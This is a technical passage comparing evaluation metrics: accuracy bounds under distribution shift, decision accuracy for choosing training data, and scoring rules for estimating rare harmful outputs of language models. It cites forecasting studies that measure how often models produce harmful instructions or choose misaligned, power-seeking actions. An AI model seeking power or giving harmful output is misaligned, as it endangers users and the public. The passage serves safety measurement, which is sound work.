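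The guarantee assumes that the critic disagrees with the classifier at least as much as the true answers do, which nobody can check without labels. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in the old and new data.

Mishra and Liu noticed that training the critic to agree with the classifier on old inputs and disagree on new ones creates a conflict when the two look alike, often producing more disagreement than necessary. Their version, ODD (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy), trains another small classifier to tell old data from new, and gives new inputs that look old less weight when training the critic to disagree. The critic then disagrees less, which raises the bound.

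The paper tests both methods and several ordinary estimators on models trained in different ways. The table covers the models trained without a method for making old and new data look alike. The bounds use the classifiers' logits. The overestimation error is the average error among estimates that were too high. The last two columns, calculated from the other figures, split each MAE into the parts that come from overestimates and underestimates.

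| Method | MAE | Coverage | Overestimation error | Part of MAE from overestimates | Part from underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 11.9 points | 10.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 16% | 12.3 points | 10.3 points | 0.2 points |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.2 points | 5.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Dis² | 15.3 points | 99% | 1.7 points | 0.02 points | 15.2 points |
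| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% | 2.9 points | 0.2 points | 11.7 points |

ATC has the lowest MAE, but its estimate is too high in 71% of cases. Dis² has the highest MAE, nearly all of it from bounds that are too low. An estimator that doesn't claim to give a bound doesn't need high coverage. If its estimates are too high as often as they are too low, its coverage is about 50%, which is fine for estimating accuracy. ATC's coverage of 29% suggests that it tends to overestimate accuracy in these tests.

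The percentages correspond to 90 of 91 cases for Dis² and 85 of 91 for ODD. The overestimation errors of 1.7 and 2.9 points therefore come from one case and six cases, which is far too few for a comparison. The number of failures is more informative. If the theory's assumptions held, δ = 1% would give about one failure in 91 cases. Dis² has one and ODD has six. If the cases were independent, a 1% failure rate would produce six or more failures only about once in 3,000 tries. Many cases share a dataset, so they aren't independent, but ODD's bounds probably still fail more often than the stated 1%.

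Whether ODD improves on Dis² depends on the user. ODD brings the bound about 3 points closer to the true accuracy on average, and its failures are small. Someone who can accept a bound that fails one time in 15 may prefer it, but Dis² is the better choice for users who need the promised 99%. Mishra and Liu also tested the gap between the true accuracy and each bound, and got a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷. This is strong evidence that ODD's bounds are higher, but adding 3 points to every Dis² bound would probably pass the same test.

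High coverage takes no skill, since an estimator that always predicts zero accuracy covers every case. One version of Dis², which trains the critic on the classifier's internal features instead of its logits, comes close to this extreme, with 100% coverage and an MAE of 28.4 points. Dropping the sampling allowance from ODD lowers its MAE from 11.9 to 9.4 points but also lowers its coverage to 49%, so the "bound" is too high about half the time.

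MAE can improve while a bound becomes less reliable. Some training methods are designed to make the internal features of old and new data look alike, which can remove information about how the new data differ. For models trained this way, ODD's MAE is 7.4 points, compared with 11.9 for the other models, but its coverage drops from 93% to 73% and its overestimation error rises from 2.9 to 7.4 points. Dis² shows the same pattern, with a lower MAE and 75% coverage.

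(In other research on uncertainty, coverage often means something else, namely how often a set of possible answers for a single input contains the right one.)

### How often the estimates pick the better option

Developers often forecast benchmark scores to decide between options, such as two sets of training data. An estimate that is 10 points too low for both does no harm if the better one still comes out ahead. Magnusson and colleagues therefore propose decision accuracy:

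decision accuracy = pairs in which the option with the higher prediction is really better / all pairs

Random guessing gives a decision accuracy of 50%. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1, so a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6.

Checking whether a prediction led to the correct decision requires training the losing options at full size too, which developers rarely do because of the cost. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points each. They then tested how well the smaller models predict which datasets produce the best billion-parameter models on ten benchmarks.

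The simplest method trains one 150-million-parameter model on each dataset and assumes that the datasets will rank in the same order for larger models. It picks the better dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs. Each small model takes only about 2% as much compute as its large counterpart, because the amount of training data grows with model size. None of the eight scaling-law versions tested made better decisions for the same compute, although scaling laws can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another, which the simple ranking can't do.

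This simple method doesn't predict the large models' accuracy. The small models' scores would usually be much too low as estimates of it, so both MAE and MAPE would be high. A method can therefore be among the best for choosing data even if it is useless for forecasting a score.

Good estimates don't guarantee good decisions either. Suppose a method has an MAE of 2 points, with normally distributed errors that are right on average. How often it picks the better of two options depends on how far apart they are, and on whether its errors on the two options tend to be the same:

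| Real difference between the options | Right choice if errors are unrelated | Right choice if errors have a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56% | 67% |
| 2 points | 71% | 96% |
| 10 points | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Methods with the same MAE can range from little better than guessing to almost always right when a developer uses them to choose the better of two options. An error shared by all predictions, such as being 3 points too high for every dataset, cancels in that comparison, but MAE counts it in full for each dataset.

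Magnusson and colleagues found that decisions are easier on benchmarks where different training data lead to very different scores, or where repeated runs with the same data give similar scores. On ARC-Easy, small models were useful for these decisions with only a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost the only predictions that beat guessing by a useful margin came from partly trained versions of the large models themselves.

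Variation between runs also limits how high decision accuracy can go. For some datasets, the benchmark accuracy of the billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs. The researchers treated the dataset with the higher average over three runs as the true winner. If two datasets each have a standard deviation of 2 points and really differ by 1 point, the better one has the higher average only about 73% of the time, so even a perfect forecaster would be marked wrong in the other 27%.

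Very low accuracies cause a different problem here than for MAPE. Small models solve almost none of the problems in programming benchmarks such as HumanEval, so their accuracies hardly differ and can't show which data are better. The researchers replaced accuracy with the average probability that the small models gave to the correct answer. This raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks but didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. The large models were still judged on ordinary accuracy. Neither MAE nor MAPE could have measured this improvement, because the average probability isn't an estimate of accuracy.

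Decision accuracy also has a weakness, since it counts every pair equally. Suppose a method ranks 24 of the 25 datasets perfectly but puts the worst one first. It gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, so its decision accuracy is 92%, but a developer who follows it will train on the worst dataset. Putting two datasets in the wrong order also counts the same whether they differ by 0.1 points or by 10.

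### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Three invented estimators for the same five models show that the best estimator depends on the purpose. One is usually close to the true accuracy, one is always 20 points too high, and one is deliberately cautious.

| True accuracy | Close estimator | High estimator | Cautious estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 50% | 15% |
| 50% | 49% | 70% | 40% |
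| 70% | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 74% | 73% | 94% | 55% |
| 78% | 74% | 98% | 62% |
| **MAE** | **2.6 points** | **20 points** | **14 points** |
| **Pearson correlation** | **0.99** | **1.00** | **0.98** |
| **Spearman correlation** | **0.7** | **1.0** | **0.9** |
| **Coverage** | **60%** | **0%** | **100%** |
| **Decision accuracy** | **80%** | **100%** | **90%** |

The close estimator is clearly the best for reporting how accurate a model is, and MAE is the right measure for this purpose. If any of the models are weak, the comparison also needs either a relative error or a separate MAE for those models. The average signed error is useful too, because it shows whether an estimator tends to overestimate or underestimate accuracy. Correlation is nearly useless here, since all three estimators have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.98.

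The high estimator is perfect for someone who only wants the models in order. Spearman correlation and decision accuracy both score it highly, and both metrics also work for methods whose output isn't an accuracy. If the error is constant, a user who later measures one model's accuracy could find the 20-point error and subtract it to get exact estimates for the rest.

A hospital that refuses to use any model with less than 50% accuracy needs a lower bound on each model's accuracy. The high estimator would accept the model with 30% accuracy, because it estimates that accuracy at exactly 50%. The cautious estimator rejects that model and accepts the three best. It also rejects the model with exactly 50% accuracy, because its safety margin puts the estimate below 50%. Coverage is the first measure to check here. The average gap between the bound and the true accuracy comes second, because a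 bound of zero would be just as safe but would reject every model. The size of the overestimates also matters, if there are enough of them to average.

A developer who will use only one of the five models wants the most accurate one, which has 78% accuracy. The high and cautious estimators both rank it first. The close estimator has by far the lowest MAE, but it ranks a model with 70% accuracy first. The most direct measure for this purpose is how much accuracy the developer loses by following the estimates, which is 8 points for the close estimator and zero for the others. Unlike decision accuracy, this measure ignores pairs that don't affect the final choice and reflects how much less accurate the chosen model is than the best one.

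Measuring this loss in percentage points again hides large relative differences between weak models. Choosing a model with 1% accuracy over one with 2% loses only one point but halves the number of problems solved. A developer who cares about that number should divide the loss by the accuracy of the best option. This division is safer than the one in MAPE because its denominator is the largest true accuracy in the comparison, which is small only when every option is weak.

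## Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

The weakest models in the examples so far solve 1% or 2% of their tasks. Some estimators predict probabilities that are millions of times smaller, such as the chance that a language model gives instructions for making a poison gas. If that chance is one in a billion per request, no ordinary test will reveal it, but a service that handles billions of requests will probably give such instructions eventually.

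Absolute error barely reflects large relative errors in estimates of very small probabilities. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of one in a hundred million is ten times the true value, yet its absolute error is less than a millionth of a percentage point. The error is large under MAPE, at 900%, but an estimate of zero would score better, at 100%.

### The Itakura–Saito loss

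Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, needed a better measure for an experiment on three small language models. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each kind, they picked up to 256 tokens that the model ranks first as the next token with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times per estimate, too few to see most of these events even once. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind.

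Let y be the true probability, ŷ the estimate, and r = y/ŷ, so that r is 10 when the estimate is ten times too low. The Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from work on speech signals, is

r − ln r − 1

The absolute log error is zero when the estimate is exact and positive otherwise. It depends only on r, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error gets the same score at one in a billion as at one in a hundred thousand. The same is true of the squared log error, (ln r)².

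| Estimate | APE | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 90% | 5.30 | 6.70 |
| Ten times too high | 900% | 5.30 | 1.40 |
| Zero | 100% | infinite | infinite |

MAPE penalizes the overestimate more, but the Itakura–Saito loss is almost five times as large for the underestimate. The gap widens quickly for larger errors. The loss is 94.4 for an estimate 100 times too low and only 3.6 for one 100 times too high.

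### What a proper scoring rule rewards

Wu and Hilton also chose this loss because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the lowest loss by reporting the probability they believe. To see why, imagine a forecaster who pays ln ŷ each time the event doesn't happen and ln ŷ + 1/ŷ each time it does. The expected payment is

ln ŷ + y/ŷ

This is lowest when ŷ = y, where it equals ln y + 1. Subtracting that minimum leaves y/ŷ − ln(y/ŷ) − 1, the Itakura–Saito loss. The loss is therefore the expected extra penalty for reporting ŷ instead of the true probability y.

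This matters most when the estimator is unsure. Suppose the true probability of a harmful output is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 in a billion. Given this uncertainty, the chance that the next request produces the output is the average of the three, 37 in a billion. Reporting that number gives the best expected score under a proper scoring rule.

| Loss | Best report, per billion | Proper scoring rule? |
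|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 1 | no |
| Absolute error | 10 | no |
| Squared log error | 10 | no |
| Squared error | 37 | yes |
| Itakura–Saito | 37 | yes |

A company that expects a billion requests should plan for 37 harmful outputs on average. It would expect 10 if it tuned its estimator by squared log error, and one if it used MAPE, because the estimate that minimizes expected MAPE is a weighted median that favours low values.

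Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, but errors on rare events barely affect it. A tenfold overestimate adds 100 million times as much squared error when the true probability is 10⁻⁵ as when it is 10⁻⁹, so the most common events in a study determine almost all of the average.

### Estimates of exactly zero

The infinite loss for a zero estimate is a practical problem because some methods often return zero. Two of Wu and Hilton's estimators use importance sampling, which samples inputs from a distribution that makes the event more likely and then corrects for the change in distribution. If none of the sampled inputs triggers the event, the estimate is zero.

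Wu and Hilton got around this by adjusting all the estimates before scoring them:

adjusted estimate = aŷᶜ + b

They chose a, b and c separately for each method and kind of text to minimize the Itakura–Saito loss. A positive b turns zeros into small positive numbers. To avoid overstating a method's accuracy, they scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

The fit requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for a rare failure in a real system. It also corrects errors that would remain when someone uses the method. For example, a method whose estimates are all exactly ten times too high would get a perfect score, because a = 0.1 corrects them all.

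After the adjustment, both importance-sampling methods beat an estimator called Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). On the largest model, their losses were 1.48 and 1.92, compared with 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant guess. Squared log error ranked the methods in the same order on all three models, so the choice between the two losses made little difference once every method had its own correction.

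### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, wanted a loss that could score the raw estimates, zeros included, and let the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. (Their symbols are the reverse of Wu and Hilton's, with q for the truth and p for the estimate.) Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss starts from a general recipe for proper scoring rules:

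loss = ∫ (t − y) w(t) dt, from t = y to t = ŷ

The integral moves from the true probability to the estimate. At each point t on the way, it adds the distance from the truth multiplied by a weight w(t). For an underestimate, the integral runs backwards and t − y is negative, so the loss is still positive. Any positive weight function gives a proper scoring rule as long as the integral is finite. Parulekar and Liu use

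w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α)

The parameter α controls how fast the weight grows as the probability approaches zero. Underestimates are closer to zero than the true value, where the weight is larger, so raising α penalizes them more heavily relative to overestimates. With ε = 0, the loss is half the squared error when α = 0 and exactly the Itakura–Saito loss when α = 2.

One more step makes the loss comparable across rare and very rare events. For an error by a given factor, the loss with ε = 0 is proportional to y^(2−α). At α = 1.5, a tenfold error would cost 100 times as much at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. Multiplying each case's loss by y^(α−2) before averaging cancels this. The costs of a tenfold error are then the same at every scale:

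| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 |

At α = 1.5, an underestimate and an overestimate by the same factor always receive the same penalty. The underestimate receives the larger penalty when α is above 1.5, and the overestimate does when α is below 1.5.

The shift ε keeps the weight finite at zero, so the loss for an estimate of zero is also finite. ε must be small compared with the true probabilities, or it distorts the loss for ordinary errors too. For α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu used 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which by their formula changes the loss by at most 5% for errors up to a factor of ten. With this value, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. The second loss is larger because zero is further from the truth, in ratio terms,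 when the event is less rare.

These penalties depend heavily on ε. Making ε 100 times smaller would multiply the penalty for a zero by roughly 10 at α = 1.5 and by 100 at α = 2. A study therefore has to report ε if it includes methods that return zeros.

Reweighting across scales can also encourage false reports, a drawback that Parulekar and Liu play down. They argue that the weights can't do this because they depend only on the true probability, so the exact estimate still has the lowest loss. But MAPE's weights also depend only on the true probability, and MAPE still rewards low estimates when the estimator is unsure. In the example with 1, 10 or 100 in a billion, the best report under the reweighted loss at α = 1.5 is 10 in a billion, the same as under squared log error, instead of the honest 37.

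At α = 2, y^(α−2) is 1 for every event, so the reweighting disappears and the best report is again 37 in a billion. But the paper also offers a "rarity premium", which multiplies each case by a further y^(−γ) so that the rarest events count for more. With α = 2 and γ = 1, the best report drops to 2.7 in a billion. A setting meant to emphasise the rarest failures would therefore reward an unsure estimator for understating their probabilities.

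### How the ranking of two estimators reverses

Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare QLD with their estimator, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), on Wu and Hilton's data. QLD splits the model's activations on random inputs into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs, and counts how often the result would produce the rare token. GA-AMLS moves simulated activations through a series of thresholds towards the rare token and multiplies together the estimated chances of passing each one.

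The average losses over the eight kinds of text are:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

When the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally (α = 1.5), GA-AMLS has the lower average loss on every model, though the two methods are nearly tied on the 2-layer model. It also has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and text. When the loss penalises underestimates more heavily (α = 2), QLD has the lower average on every model, by a factor of 5 to 85, and the lower loss in all 24 combinations. The older losses also rank the methods differently, with GA-AMLS better on squared log error and QLD better on Itakura–Saito loss.

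QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, while GA-AMLS is more accurate overall but sometimes far too low. At α = 2, QLD's loss is between 3 and 7 on most kinds of text. An estimate 400 times too high has a loss of about 5, so QLD can have the lower loss even when its estimates are very inaccurate. An estimate 100,000 times too low has a loss of about 100,000. A single one among 256 tokens would add about 390 to the average, compared with only about 2.4 at α = 1.5.

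Parulekar and Liu describe QLD's overestimates as a safeguard against missing a danger. A proper scoring rule might also favour higher estimates here for a statistical reason. Suppose the true probabilities behind a given estimate are spread log-normally, with the estimate as their median and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Their average is then 14 times the estimate, because the few much higher values outweigh the many lower ones, so the estimate understates the expected number of failures by that factor. GA-AMLS's errors vary by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude from token to token, so its estimates may need a considerable upward correction before anyone uses them to predict the number of failures.

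Averages of this kind remain sensitive to a few bad cases. The near-tie on the 2-layer model at α = 1.5 comes from the hexadecimal text, where GA-AMLS has a loss of 273. Over the other seven kinds of text, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 19 and QLD has 52. The ranking also depends on how rare the events are. GA-AMLS clearly does better for the rarest events on all three models, but QLD does better on the two larger models for events more common than about one in two million.

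The importance-sampling methods, which had beaten QLD in the earlier study, did far worse without the adjustment. On the 4-layer model at α = 1.5, their losses were 380 and 707, compared with 47 for QLD. Most of the difference probably comes from estimates of zero, which now count against them, although Parulekar and Liu had also improved QLD's estimates by fixing a bug.

### How forecasting studies score rare behaviour

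Other researchers use simpler measures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. They use 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. Their method fits a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extends it, while the baseline fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries.

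They report two errors for each forecast: the average absolute error and the average absolute log error in base 10, which is the absolute log ratio expressed in orders of magnitude. They explain that the first reveals mistakes about large probabilities and the second reveals mistakes about small ones. For specific harmful outputs, the log error was 1.7 for their method and 2.4 for the baseline, which correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. All the absolute errors were below 0.02, so a reader who saw only those might think both methods were excellent.

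In another test, they predicted how likely a model was to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. These probabilities can be large, and both error measures were informative. Their method had errors of 0.05 and 0.06, while the baseline had 0.12 on both.

The average log error can also hide how much the errors vary between forecasts. In the test with harmful outputs, 72% of the main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average log error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

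Log error doesn't distinguish between forecasts that are too high and too low, so Jones and colleagues count the underestimates separately. Their method was too low 34% of the time and the baseline 72%. They call both methods biased because an unbiased one should be too low half the time. That standard is right for a forecast of the median, but a forecast of the average should be too low less often, only about 13% of the time in the log-normal example above.

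Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, repeat each estimate many times and report the log error that 95% of the runs stay within, rather than an average. They do this because squared relative error depends on rare, enormous misses that a limited number of runs may not include. Suppose an estimator returns zero in 99% of runs and 100 times the truth in the rest. It is right on average, and its mean squared relative error is 99. But there is an 82% chance that 20 runs would all return zero, giving a measured error of only 1. The log error of each zero is infinite, so those same 20 runs would reveal the failure.

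Two other studies avoid or limit the problem of zeros. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) scores estimates by their average log ratio to a reference from 10,000 samples, and in one chart treats anything below 10⁻⁶ as 10⁻⁶. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, take harmful requests that a model refused 100 times out of 100 and test whether an estimator gives higher values to those that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. This test is sensible for deciding which requests to investigate first, but it doesn't measure the size of the error, so an estimator that was 1,000 times too high for every request would do as well as an accurate one.

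*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a more realistic check, comparing its forecasts with how often models misbehaved after release. Its largest miss for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour that was 21 times as common as predicted. The percentage error for this underestimate would be 95%, less than the 100% for an overestimate of twice the true rate. The Itakura–Saito loss would be 17.0 for the underestimate and 0.19 for the overestimate.

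The study also scores forecasts by negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. This is another proper scoring rule, but for rare events it penalises a tenfold overestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold underestimate, the opposite of the Itakura–Saito loss. A proper scoring rule can therefore be unsuitable for a user who mainly fears underestimates. In 11 of 20 categories, the new method had a better negative log-likelihood than a forecast that repeats the previous model's rate, but its average was no better.

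### Knowing the truth and choosing the costs

All the losses based on y/ŷ require a true probability to compare with, and measuring a very small one by brute force takes many samples. Even with 4.3 billion samples, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times, so the "true" value has a standard error of 48%. Yang and colleagues note that reducing this to 10% takes about 100 billion samples. An error of 48% is small next to estimates off by a factor of 100, but it could easily change the result of a close comparison. When Parulekar and Liu left out the events with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5.

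In principle, a proper scoring rule can compare two estimators from observed outcomes, without the true probability. The forecaster's payments described earlier depend only on the estimate and the outcome, and the average difference in payments between two estimators equals the difference in their Itakura–Saito loss. But if no failure occurs in the test, the lower estimate always scores better, and a single failure can reverse the result. With estimates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, the first forecaster pays about 100 million for one failure and the second about a billion. A useful comparison needs enough data to contain many failures, and that data is missing when failures are rare.

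The user also has to decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest starting from a concrete judgement, such as how many times worse it is to be ten times too low than ten times too high. A ratio of 5 gives an α just above 2, and a ratio of 100 gives an α of 3. The judgement has to be about an error of a specific size, because the penalties for underestimates and overestimates become nearly equal for small errors, whatever α is.

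They recommend an α of 1.5 for comparing methods in general, 1.7 to 2.2 for monitoring a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. A tenfold underestimate is penalized 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate when α is 3, and about 350,000 times as heavily when α is 6, so an auditor still has to work out how bad each mistake would be before choosing a value.
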